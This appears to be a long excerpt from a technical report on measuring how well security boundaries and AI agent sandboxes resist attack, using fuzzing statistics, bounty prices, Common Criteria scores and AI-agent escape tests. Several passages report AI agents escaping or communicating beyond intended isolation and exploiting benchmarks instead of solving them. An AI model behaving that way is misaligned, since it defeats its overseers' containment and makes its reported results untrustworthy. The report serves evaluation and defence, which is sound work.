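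### Inputs that somebody chooses

The harder condition is that future inputs must resemble the test inputs. Let D(x) be the probability that the test generates input x. The failure rate in the test is the sum of D(x) over every input that causes a failure. This is the quantity that 3/n limits and that f₁/n is meant to bound. In use, the inputs follow some other distribution, A(x). If no failing input is more than c times as likely in use as it was in the test, then

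failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test

For ordinary users, c may be small. If testers run 300 million inputs without a failure, and users are at most ten times as likely as testers to send any given failing input, the limit rises only from one in 100 million to one in 10 million. But an attacker who knows of one failing input x can send it every time, so A(x) is 1, c is at least 1/D(x), and the inequality no longer limits the probability of failure.

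Suppose a program fails only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value. A random generator has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of producing that value per input, so at 10 trillion inputs a day it would take about 5,000 years on average. A person or an AI model that can read the code may work out the value and supply it on the first attempt. The fuzzing log would accurately show that random inputs almost never cause the failure, but the boundary would still not resist this attacker.

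The Good-Turing estimate has the same problem. It gives the chance that the fuzzer's next input will do something new, but an attacker looks for inputs that the fuzzer would not produce. Running the same fuzzer for longer reduces f₁/n but does not necessarily make the tested inputs more like the ones an attacker would choose.

### What remains of the bound

The limit remains valid for the distribution that the testers used, and some threats come close to that distribution. An agent that damages files by mistake is not searching for a rare input, so the zero-failure limit is useful for judging the risk of such accidents if testers draw their trials from the tasks that agents perform. A team can also run the same fuzzer on its boundary before and after a change to check whether the change introduced failures of the kind the fuzzer can trigger.

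Another reply is to use Bayesian methods, which can combine test results with evidence about how the software was built. These methods rely on a distinction that *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* draws between a system's true probability of failure, which is usually unknown, and the probability that an assessor can justify from the evidence. A conservative version assumes as little as possible about what the evidence does not establish.

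Suppose a mathematical proof and an expert review make an assessor 90% sure that a program has no flaw at all. The assessor knows nothing about the possible flaw in the remaining 10%, including its chance p of causing a failure on each input. After n clean tests, the chance of a failure on the next input is

0.1p(1 − p)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

The tests would probably have revealed a flaw with a large p, and a flaw with a very small p will rarely cause a failure. For 300 tests, the worst case is a p of about 0.35%, where the formula gives a chance of failure of roughly one in 7,600. The assessor can therefore claim that the chance of failure is no higher than that, whatever p is. The tests alone gave an upper limit of 1%, but that is a confidence limit, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

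This claim also applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Against an attacker who would find any flaw that exists, the assessor needs the probability that the program contains one, which is

0.1(1 − p)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the possible flaw is the eight-byte kind, with p equal to one in 2⁶⁴, this probability stays at 10% after either 300 or 300 billion clean tests. The assessor's confidence against such an attacker comes entirely from the proof and the review.

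## Hours, prices and points: measuring the effort of a breach

A clean fuzzing record is weak evidence of how well a boundary would hold against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Another approach is to measure how much effort that attacker would need to breach the boundary. Researchers have measured this effort in hours of work, bounty programmes put a price on it, and certification laboratories score it in points.

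### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers measure a machine's reliability by its time to failure. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed measuring a system's security by the effort needed to breach it. They argued that time is the wrong variable for deliberate attacks because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort covers the attacker's money, working time, ability and experience, including practice on other systems. It also covers bribes, which take almost no time and are more likely to succeed the larger they are.

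If E is the effort spent up to the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system survives e units of effort. The hazard rate is the chance that the next small unit of effort causes a breach, given that none has happened so far. In the simplest case the hazard rate is a constant λ, which gives an exponential distribution:

R(e) = exp(−λe)

The mean effort to breach is then 1/λ. If the mean is 100 hours, the system has a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours of attack. An attacker who has already worked 100 hours without success still needs another 100 on average, because under this distribution past failures make no difference.

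To get a yearly probability of a breach, an operator would also have to know how much effort attackers spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues left that out on purpose, because they regarded it as a property of the system's surroundings, unlike resistance to a given effort, which they regarded as a property of the system.

They also listed reasons the hazard rate might not be constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes the rate fall as they run out of good ones. But attackers also learn from failure, which makes it rise. For example, someone guessing among 1,000 equally likely passwords has a 0.1% chance of success on the first guess but a 1% chance on the next guess after 900 failures. The two effects might cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues considered this a question for experiments. R(e) may also never reach zero, in which case even unlimited effort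 might not produce a breach.

Attackers can also invent new methods, so an analyst cannot list all possible attacks in advance. If several attackers work independently and the hazard rate is constant, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people working for one hour each are as dangerous as one person working for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was realistic.

The value of a breach depends on who is judging it, because the attacker's gain rarely equals the owner's loss, and the owner may not notice the breach at all. Breaches can also cluster, since some flaws are easy to use again after the first success. Littlewood and colleagues therefore defined E as the effort up to the first breach that uses a particular flaw. When thousands of operators run the same software, the first attacker may have to spend all of that effort and later attackers very little.

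### Students against a university network

Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers try to breach a real system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports a pilot experiment of this kind at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server, and other people kept using it as normal. The attackers were mostly final-year computer engineering students with ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations.

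Of the 22 people who attended the briefing, 13 submitted at least one report. In seven weeks they sent 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first days. The researchers warned against reading much into these totals, because some students reported as one breach what others reported as two, and some reported only large successes.

Effort was even harder to record. The computers logged more than 73,000 commands but could not record the time students spent thinking. Some students reported their planning time, while others counted only time at the keyboard. Some ran programs on many machines at once, and others prepared an attack and waited for another user to trigger it. Olovsson and colleagues found no way to combine working time, computing time and waiting time into one number.

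Differences in skill made the hours even harder to compare. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, but at least one took much longer than most of the others because they had to look up the details in manuals. Some students stopped once they had full control of the server, disappointed that it had been so easy, so the experiment shows little about what further effort would have achieved. The system's owner noticed almost nothing and took only one action that was definitely a response to an attacker. An estimate of the effort needed for a breach would have been far too high if it had been based on what the owner noticed.

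Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, used data from a student intrusion experiment, together with experience from similar ones, to divide an attack into three phases:

- In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system. Breaches are rare and mostly a matter of luck.
- In the standard attack phase, attackers use methods that are already known, and the probability of a breach is considerably higher.
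- In the innovative attack phase, they have to devise methods of their own, and the probability falls again.

The times between breaches in the standard phase appeared to follow an exponential distribution. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) concluded that traditional reliability methods might therefore apply to security. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory later read the experiments as showing an average of about four hours between breaches for a team of two. With an exponential distribution and a four-hour mean, a team would have about a 14% chance of working eight hours without a breach.

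This result covers only the phase in which ready-made methods work. In the pilot, about two thirds of the methods relied on weaknesses or software the students seem to have already known about. A fully patched isolation layer gives attackers few such openings, so they would soon reach the innovative phase, for which Jonsson and Olovsson reported no such regularity. The four-hour figure is more relevant to a product that is missing a published fix, as Arrakis was when Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined it.

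Data from working networks are less regular. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, US Army researchers tested whether intrusion reports from several organisations arrived at random with a constant average rate, as exponential gaps would imply. Reports from at least some of the organisations clearly did not. The reports recorded the calendar time at which analysts detected infections from many attackers, so they do not contradict the student experiment. But they show that an owner cannot assume a constant rate per hour of effort will produce a constant rate per month.

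### A formula with a skill level

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, the Idaho researchers McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) made the student result part of a general formula. They wanted to measure how much a set of security improvements had helped an industrial control system. Their model distinguishes three situations. An attacker who already has a working exploit for a known flaw needs one working day on average. An attacker who knows of a flaw but has no exploit needs 5.8 days for each attempt to find or write one. If no known flaw will work, the attacker has to discover a new one or wait for someone else to publish it.

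The one-day figure rested on weak evidence. McQueen and colleagues could not tell whether the four hours from Chalmers were the team's total or each member's time. They chose eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because another expert had written that preparing a serious attack takes a few days.

For a new flaw, the expected time in days is

t = (1/s − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

where s is the share of flaws that an attacker of a given skill can use. The 30.42 days are an estimate of the average gap between new flaws, based on Rescorla's data on operating systems. To estimate s, one expert on the team judged 20 flaws from a public database. The last column below applies the formula to a component with no known flaws.

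| Skill level | Share of flaws the attacker can use | Expected time to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 193 days |
| Beginner | 30% | 92 days |
| Intermediate | 55% | 46 days |
| Expert | 100% | 21 days |

The formula gives these same times for every product without known flaws, whether it is a container runtime or a microVM monitor. Only known flaws could make the results differ between products, so the formula has the same problems as a CVE count. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later criticised the original metric for mathematical and methodological shortcomings.

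The model was more useful for identifying where improvements help. In the Idaho case study, engineers had removed 86% of the system's known vulnerabilities. But the easiest route for an attacker still ran through a component where they had removed only 42%, and the estimated time to compromise that component rose by only 13% to 30%. Similarly, strengthening an AI agent's isolation layer adds little if the easiest way out is through a network proxy.

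### What it costs to break

Money gives a common unit for some of the quantities that the Chalmers researchers could not add up. Anyone who sells a way into a system presumably expects the price to cover their time, skill and equipment. In 2002, Stuart Schechter proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest price at which somebody would find and supply a new vulnerability. A vendor could estimate this price by offering a public reward and raising it until somebody claimed it. The highest unclaimed reward would be a lower limit on the cost, and the claimed reward would be an upper limit.

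The largest published reward for escaping a virtual machine on Linux comes from kvmCTF, Google's bounty programme for KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. At its launch in June 2024, the programme offered $250,000 for a full escape and between $10,000 and $100,000 for lesser results (Google, 2024). Google had announced lower amounts eight months earlier, according to Vumetric's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* (2023).

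| What the participant demonstrates | Announced October 2023 | Offered June 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to host memory of their choice | $34,999 | $100,000 | 2.9 times |
| Reading host memory of their choice | $24,999 | $50,000 | 2.0 times |
| Stopping the host from working | $14,999 | $20,000 | 1.3 times |

Writing to host memory probably did not become almost three times as hard in eight months while stopping the host became only a third harder. The rules may explain part of the difference, since the first announcement also invited exploits for already known flaws. But Google sets the amounts by the severity of the attack, meaning the damage to the defender rather than the attacker's work. For some of the smaller rewards, participants may also use a host with a memory-error detector switched on, and triggering the detector is enough proof.

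### A reward nobody has claimed

Suppose a researcher would have to spend C on a search and has a probability p of being the first to succeed. If the money is the only motive, the search is worthwhile when

pB > C

where B is the reward. With a reward of $250,000 and a 5% chance of success, the researcher will stay away if the search costs more than $12,500. An unclaimed reward of $250,000 therefore does not show that a search would cost $250,000. It may only show that the people who considered searching thought their chances were poor. And if few people have heard of the offer, it shows even less.

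Two flaws made public in 2026 illustrate the gap. Januscape, the flaw in KVM, was about 16 years old when developers patched it in June. *Арендовал виртуалку* (Antipov, 2026) describes another, which let a virtual machine gain full control of its host and had gone unnoticed in the Linux kernel for two years. Januscape was in the code for almost two years after Google first offered $250,000, and the other flaw was there for much of that time. Either flaw might have been ineligible for the reward, because a programme's rules may exclude some processors or optional features. In that case the reward, however large, could not have measured the strength of those parts of the boundary.

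Vercel, a cloud company, runs code from customers and their AI agents in Firecracker microVMs. In August 2026 it opened a bounty for breaking out of this actual agent sandbox, with a total pool of $1 million. In early October its chief executive confirmed a previously unknown flaw found by the researcher Paulos Yibelo. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Yibelo reportedly received $50,000, the top of the range for one finding. Because no single escape could earn the whole pool, $50,000 is the figure to compare with other prices.

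Antipov (2026) noted in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that Firecracker had withstood a similar test only a month before. Anyone who had taken that result as a lower limit on the effort needed to escape would have had to revise the limit within weeks, even though the software had not necessarily become weaker.

It is also unclear what the $50,000 paid for. Blanco (2026), in *PwnEscape*, reports that the flaw leaked host memory from Vercel's production sandboxes, and that Yibelo gained full control of a host only in a private laboratory. Under Google's tiers, reading host memory would earn up to $50,000 and a full escape $250,000. The flaw might not have qualified for Google's programme. Wallen, in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, calls it a flaw in KVM, but Blanco places it in the host kernel's networking code. A researcher's payment could therefore depend on which part of the kernel contained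 the flaw, even though the location would not matter to an attacker.

A claimed reward is also a limited guide to cost. Researchers decide whether to sell after they have paid for the search, so they may accept less than they spent. The reward may also exceed the cost, if they found the flaw in an afternoon. Some researchers also work for reputation. At Chalmers, most of the students asked said the prize had not affected what they did and their own interest had mattered more.

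### Rival buyers, secrecy and the law

The same exploit can have several prices. When Google (2021) raised its rewards for attacks on the Linux kernel, it noted that an exploit that also worked on Android could earn up to $250,000 more from a separate programme. The extra money reflects Google's stake in Android phones rather than extra work by the researcher. Google also noted that its hardened test system ruled out the easiest techniques, so the reward was for attacking a more difficult target than an ordinary Linux machine. Three months later, Google (2022) was offering to double any reward a researcher gave to charity.

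Other buyers may want to use a flaw rather than repair it. They can pay for exclusivity and silence, which a public bounty doesn't provide. A public reward can remain unclaimed because someone has sold the flaw elsewhere for more or earns more by using it. Public bounties therefore show an operator only the prices of people who are willing to disclose. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 6% of the flaws in the private collection that RAND studied.

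The law affects prices in both directions. A researcher in an official programme can accept a lower payment because they have permission to attack the target. A criminal seller may want more to compensate for the risk of prosecution, but may also have to accept less because a buyer cannot easily check the goods or enforce a contract. Littlewood and colleagues counted the consequences of detection as a negative reward. The price of an escape therefore reflects both its technical difficulty and the risk of getting caught, so tougher policing could raise the price without any change to the boundary.

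### Attack potential in points

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products, uses expert judgement rather than markets. Laboratory staff evaluating a product look for possible attacks and calculate the "attack potential" each requires. The general tables in the evaluators' manual, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, assign points for five factors.

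| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
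| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

Elapsed time covers identifying the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity is the access to the target that the attack requires. The evaluator adds up the points and looks up the total.

| Points needed for the attack | The product resists attackers with this potential |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | no rating |
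| 10–13 | Basic |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | Moderate |
| 25 or more | High |

In a hypothetical attack on an open-source isolation layer, an expert (6 points) needs two months (7 points) to find and exploit a flaw. The other three factors add nothing because the code is public, the attacker can install a copy at home, and an ordinary computer is sufficient. The total is 13, so the product resists only attackers with Basic potential.

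Now suppose a company offers a modified version only as a hosted service. The attack requires design documents that the company shares under confidentiality agreements (3 points) and up to a month of access to the live service (4 points). The total rises to 20, which lifts the rating two levels to Moderate. The flaw and the expert's work are the same, so the added points come entirely from how the company runs the product.

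The lowest-scoring successful attack determines the product's rating, so one attack that scores 9 points denies it any rating, even if all the others score 25. The evaluators can score only attacks that they have thought of, which is the problem of invention that Littlewood and colleagues described. Small differences in judgement can also change the rating. If the evaluators of the open-source layer had thought that the expert would need nine weeks instead of eight, the time would have earned 10 points, and the total of 16 would have raised the rating to Enhanced-Basic.

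The points have no unit, and the levels sort attacks into classes, so a score of 20 does not mean twice the effort of a score of 10. For example, six months of work by a layman scores 17 points, and so does a one-day attack by an expert who has sensitive design information and moderate access. The tables don't show that these two attacks are equally likely or equally expensive.

### Safes and named tools

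Safe makers use a simpler scale. UL, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its door resists a skilled team using common hand tools and portable power tools for 15 minutes. TL-30 means 30 minutes against a somewhat longer list of tools, and higher classes add cutting torches and explosives. The testers can study the construction plans beforehand, and only the time they spend working on the safe counts.

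The rating gives an amount of effort together with the attacker's equipment and knowledge. It also helps with planning, because a safe that lasts 15 minutes may be enough if the alarm brings a guard within ten. The operator of an agent sandbox could use a figure in hours the same way, if somebody would notice the attempt and stop it in time. This can't be assumed, since the owner of the Chalmers network noticed hardly anything in seven weeks.

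A burglar who has drilled through one safe door has to drill through the next one too, even if it is the same model, but a software exploit that took an expert two months may work on every unpatched copy within minutes. The hours of effort for an isolation layer therefore apply only to the first copy an attacker breaks, while the UL minutes apply to each safe.

### When the attacker rents a model

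AI models change the cost of both skill and working time. In April 2026, Anthropic published the cost of a search in which Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

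The cost of finding this one flaw could therefore be put at $50, at several hundred dollars if the total is divided equally among the findings, or at almost $20,000 if only this flaw was useful to the attacker. The total is the relevant figure for someone planning a search. Even the total is not the price of an escape, because the OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine rather than take control of it.

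If a search for a breach costs $20,000, a $250,000 bounty makes it profitable on average when its chance of success is above 8%, and a $50,000 bounty does so above 40%. If a new model can do the same search for $2,000, these thresholds fall to 0.8% and 4%. A bounty that nobody claimed before the new model came out is then poor evidence of what a breach costs afterwards. Keeping the offer open can update the evidence, because searchers can try again with each new model. If the bounty stays unclaimed and we know that people searched with the new model, the lower limit on the cost of a breach also applies to attackers who use that model.

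Estimates that assume a fixed level of skill have no such correction. In McQueen and colleagues' model, a novice needs 193 days to compromise a component without known flaws and an expert needs 21. If an AI model gave the novice an expert's abilities, the estimate would fall by a factor of nine even though the component had not changed. The model's figures of 5.8 days to produce an exploit and 30.42 days between new flaws, both from data more than 20 years old, would also need replacing.

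Evaluators can recalculate the Common Criteria scores in the same way. If a proficient person with an AI model can do in one week what took the expert two months, the attack scores 3 points for expertise instead of 6, and 1 for time instead of 7. Evaluators would also have to decide whether the model is specialised equipment. The manual gives hundreds of linked computers as an example, which resembles a large search with many agents. But anyone with an account can rent a public model, which suggests standard equipment.

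| Product | Expert without AI | With AI, as specialised equipment | With AI, as standard equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source layer | 13, Basic | 8, no rating | 4, no rating |
| Hosted version | 20, Moderate | 15, Enhanced-Basic | 11, Basic |

Every product in the table loses at least one level without any change to its code. Certificates under the international agreement normally remain valid for five years, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after it announced Mythos Preview. A certificate still correctly records what the evaluators judged on the day they issued it, but a buyer who uses it to judge resistance to current attackers has to check which tools the evaluators assumed.

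AI attackers solve one of the problems from Chalmers, because their effort is easy to record. The provider charges for every token, and a log can include the reasoning as well as the commands. But a token is no more uniform than an hour of work. A million tokens from one model may achieve what another cannot do with a hundred million, and providers change their prices. A cost in dollars is meaningful only with the name of the model, the date and the software that directed the model.

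Runs of one model are not independent attackers either, because they share the same training and are likely to overlook the same things. The thousandth run therefore probably adds less than the first. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether cooperating attackers could be made diverse, so that one would tend to succeed where another failed. Someone with a fixed budget could now try this by dividing it among several models. If a tester spends the whole budget on one model, the test may overstate the effort a real attacker would need.

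Limits on access are less likely to become outdated. In the example of the hosted service, 7 of the original 20 points came from confidential documents and restricted access, and these points remained in the score with AI. A better model may remove some of them by needing less time on the service or working out some of the confidential details itself, but it still cannot send requests to a service it has no way to reach.

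## Testing a boundary with AI agents

An operator can test a sandbox by having an AI model look for a way out, as an attacker might rent one to do. The operator places an AI agent inside the boundary, tells it to get out, repeats the attempt many times and counts the successes. The agent can attack the configuration and the permitted services as well as the isolation layer, so this test can cover the whole boundary.

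The success rate depends on the model, its budget, its instructions, any weaknesses the tester has planted, and the boundary itself. A low rate can therefore mean a strong boundary or a weak tester. In this invented example, two models each try to leave two boundaries:

| | Boundary A | Boundary B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 20% |
| Stronger model | 80% | 50% |

If one vendor tests A with the weaker model and another tests B with the stronger one, both will report 50%, although B is harder for either model to leave.

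### Separating the tester's skill from the boundary's strength

Running several models against several boundaries makes it possible to estimate skill and strength separately. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI tests, describes a family of statistical models that estimate both the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test item. Applied to boundaries, the simplest version would be

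log[p/(1 − p)] = skill of the model − difficulty of the boundary

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the table, moving from A to B divides the odds of success by four for both models (from 1:1 to 1:4, and from 4:1 to 1:1). The estimated difference between the boundaries is therefore the same whichever model does the testing.

If no model gets past a boundary, the data give only a lower limit on its difficulty, and any exact figure comes from the analyst's assumptions. This method is therefore least informative about the strongest boundaries. It also assumes that a more skilled model does better on every task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks, so a single number only approximates a model's skill.

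Rates from separate studies are harder to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined attack success rates in tests that try to make AI systems misbehave. They argue that two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. They found that studies of AI attacks often make comparisons like that of two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under an old one. One study may report the success rate of single attempts, while another counts a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. Running more trials would make both figures more precise, but they would still measure different things.

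### Instructions and budget

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, including choosing its instructions, tools and supporting software. Small choices can have large effects. Rashidi describes a study of how often coding agents take actions that nobody asked for. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent had authority to do, the measured rate for one product rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The study did not measure escapes, but a tester who left such a sentence in the instructions could easily conclude that a boundary was strong when the agent had simply obeyed and not tried to cross it. In another study Rashidi reviewed, researchers ran the same model with five different sets of supporting software on 33 hacking exercises, and no set was best on all of them.

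The token budget limits how long the agent can keep trying. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If the example follows that pattern, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, so the same model would almost never succeed with 1 million tokens, and a tester who stopped there would report that the boundary had held.

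A tight token limit affects difficult tasks most. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A limit of 50 million tokens would therefore end most attempts at a week's worth of expert work long before the agent could finish, and escaping a well-built isolation layer may well require that much work.

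In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with compute budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. They compare a low score on a small budget to a human expert's score under severe time pressure, and conclude that testers should report results as a curve over the budget. The low end of the curve indicates what attackers with little money could do, and the high end what well-funded ones could do. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last value is only a lower limit on the model's ability, and therefore an upper limit on how well the boundary would resist the same model with a larger budget.

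A tester can also express the results as a cost. Irregular, a security company that worked with UK AISI on the budget study, proposes the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is close to the attacker's cost that bounties are meant to reveal. But it can't be calculated for a boundary that held throughout the test, because the number of successes is zero.

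### A test environment stronger than its target

An agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find them in the test instead of the target. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that exploiting a security benchmark can be easier than solving it. They cite an audit in which agents exploited some widely used benchmarks at a rate of 100%. In most fields, cheating on a test doesn't show the skill being tested, but Abdelnabi and colleagues note that cheating on a security test takes the same ability as solving it.

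They conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-examined cryptographic library and the test runs on an ordinary Linux machine, an agent may find it easier to escape the container than to find a subtle flaw in the library. A high score would then be weak evidence about the library's security.

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, the constraints that training places on an agent's behaviour, from outer protections, which are built into the environment. Outer protections include hardware-enforced isolation and separate privileges for the agent and the answers. Current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, so their designers are trusting the agent to attempt the intended task. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this the wrong assumption for a test of adversarial thinking.

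The distinction also affects what a success rate means. If an agent stays inside because its training makes it reluctant to attack, the low rate reflects that reluctance, and the operator has learned little about how the outer protections would hold against a model without it.

Their requirement is awkward when the target is a containment boundary, because the tester needs a stronger boundary around it. UK AISI tests containers inside a hardened virtual machine. A test of a microVM would need something stronger, such as a separate physical machine with no network connection. But to confirm that the outer boundary is stronger, the tester would need the kind of measurement that the test is meant to provide. Even without that measurement, nesting means an agent has to get through the inner boundary before it can attack the outer one, unless a shared service offers a way around both.

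Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest several ways to find out whether a test has gone wrong:

- Testers can hide random values, known as canaries, in places that an honest agent has no reason to look. If an agent reproduces one, its score is not trustworthy.
- They can record the agent's actions from outside its environment and check how it reached its result. An agent might, for example, write a faulty test program, see it crash and report the crash as a flaw in the target.
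- They can run each task many times and report the worst result and the spread as well as the average.
- They can instruct agents to cheat and see whether any succeed within a fixed budget, such as $10,000.

Abdelnabi and colleagues call the budget a coarse proxy for security, not a guarantee. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so $10,000 would pay for roughly 1,000 runs. If all 1,000 failed to escape, the zero-failure bound would put that agent's success rate below 0.3% per run. At a true rate of 0.3%, there would still be a 95% chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 runs.

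Some of what Abdelnabi and colleagues treat as contamination is useful evidence about a boundary. If an agent looks up a published solution, its score overstates its own ability, but a real attacker could read the same page. If an agent escapes by a route the tester did not intend, the result is not a valid measure of the planned task, but the route is a real weakness if the deployed boundary has it too. A tester therefore has to decide before the test whether to measure the model or the boundary.

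### The parts that failed in 2026

The boundaries that failed in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were part of tests of hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a package repository they were all permitted to use, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another.

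The separation between OpenAI's agents failed at a permitted service, while Anthropic traced its four incidents to a configuration that left the network open. Most current measures would have missed both weaknesses because they describe the isolation layer. Sharing the repository or opening the network would not have changed the number of permitted system calls, the fuzzing record of a virtual machine monitor or the bounty for kernel flaws.

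A test with agents could have exposed either weakness, but only if someone had designed it to look for them. The exercises' scores measured whether agents solved the assigned tasks, not whether they stayed inside the boundary. An agent could fail its task and still cross the boundary, or solve it without crossing. This is a practical reason for the outside monitoring that Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend.

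### Zero escapes on a fixed test set

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes UK AISI's container benchmark, which was built by planting known weaknesses. Its scores therefore measure how well models exploit those weaknesses, not the chance that a boundary has an unknown flaw. Edera, which sells a product that runs each workload in a small virtual machine on a Xen-based hypervisor, has since used the benchmark's 18 scenarios to support a claim about this different kind of boundary. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports zero escapes for a properly configured deployment and an expected escape rate that falls from about 50% with Docker to zero.

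| Edera's result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Blocked | 16 |
| Mitigated | 1 |
| Exposed by the operator's configuration | 1 |
| Total | 18 |

The company ran 14 of the scenarios on a live system and judged the other four from the product's design. One of the 14 was the exposed scenario, which Edera excludes from the headline figure because the operator can avoid the setting involved. The other 13 produced no escapes. Even if those 13 were a random sample of the attacks the product will face, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate would still be about 21%.

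The scenarios are not a random sample. They describe weaknesses in containers, and some depend on components that Edera's product does not contain, such as runc, which two of them need. Blocking these attacks shows that the product avoids those flaws, which is a real advantage over a container. But Edera's customers depend on the hypervisor for their isolation, and the benchmark excludes attacks on hypervisors, so the result would have been the same if that hypervisor had contained a serious unknown flaw.

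NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the test contains only a selection of those questions. Claims like Edera's conflate the two. Reporting no escapes in the tested scenarios is like reporting benchmark accuracy, while saying the escape rate is zero is a claim about a wider population, which in security includes attacks that nobody has invented yet.

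Edera also ran a test more relevant to unknown flaws. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 full privileges inside one of its virtual machines and the product's documentation, then told it to break out. Staff answered the model's questions. The model spent days looking for a way out but did not succeed.

This search is better evidence than the 18 scenarios because it targeted the product's actual boundary and gave the model more help than most attackers would get. But it was only one search by one model. If it is counted as a single failed trial, the chance that the next such search succeeds could be as high as 95%, at the 95% confidence level. Counting each of the model's many attempts as a trial would lower that limit, but the attempts were not independent. Stronger models have appeared since, and the result sets no limit on what they could do.

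### Rerunning the same test

Testing with agents is more useful when the aim is to detect a change. A tester can save the boundary's configuration, the model version, the instructions and the budget, then repeat the test with one of them changed. If an agent escapes from a new release of a sandbox, the tester can replay the same attempt against the old release to see whether the update made the escape possible. A record of CVEs doesn't allow such a controlled comparison, because nobody can hold constant the effort people worldwide put into finding vulnerabilities from year to year.

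The same set-up can also test new models against an unchanged boundary. If a new model gets out where earlier ones did not, the operator learns that the old result no longer applies to current attackers. The operator can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out, without waiting for a researcher to claim a bounty or for a flaw to enter a public catalogue. Older models are still worth keeping in the test, because newer ones do worse on some tasks and could miss an escape route that an older one would find.

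A verified escape proves that a route out exists, even if it is the only success in 1,000 runs, whereas a failed attempt does not prove that there is no route. Developers can use the record of the escape to repair the flaw, then keep rerunning the same attempt to check that the flaw has not returned.

A fixed test loses value over time, because developers patch the flaws it contains and later models may have trained on published solutions. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to data sets for detecting network intrusions that were obsolete within two years but that researchers kept using for more than a decade. UK AISI keeps some of its escape scenarios private, partly to protect the integrity of its tests.

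Abdelnabi and colleagues propose updating security benchmarks like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They would keep a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and add a changing set based on recent disclosures and competitions. If the same model with the same budget succeeded less often on the stable set, that would be evidence that the boundary had improved against those attacks. The changing set would show whether the boundary also resists newer attacks, but its scores from different years would not be directly comparable because the tasks would differ.

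## What published criteria require of a security metric

There are also general reasons to doubt that software has a measurable strength. One is that layered software defences are more brittle than a bridge, whose load limit engineers can calculate without loading it until it collapses. A single flaw can defeat a whole layer of defence, and an attacker with their own copy of the software can probe each layer in private for as long as they like.

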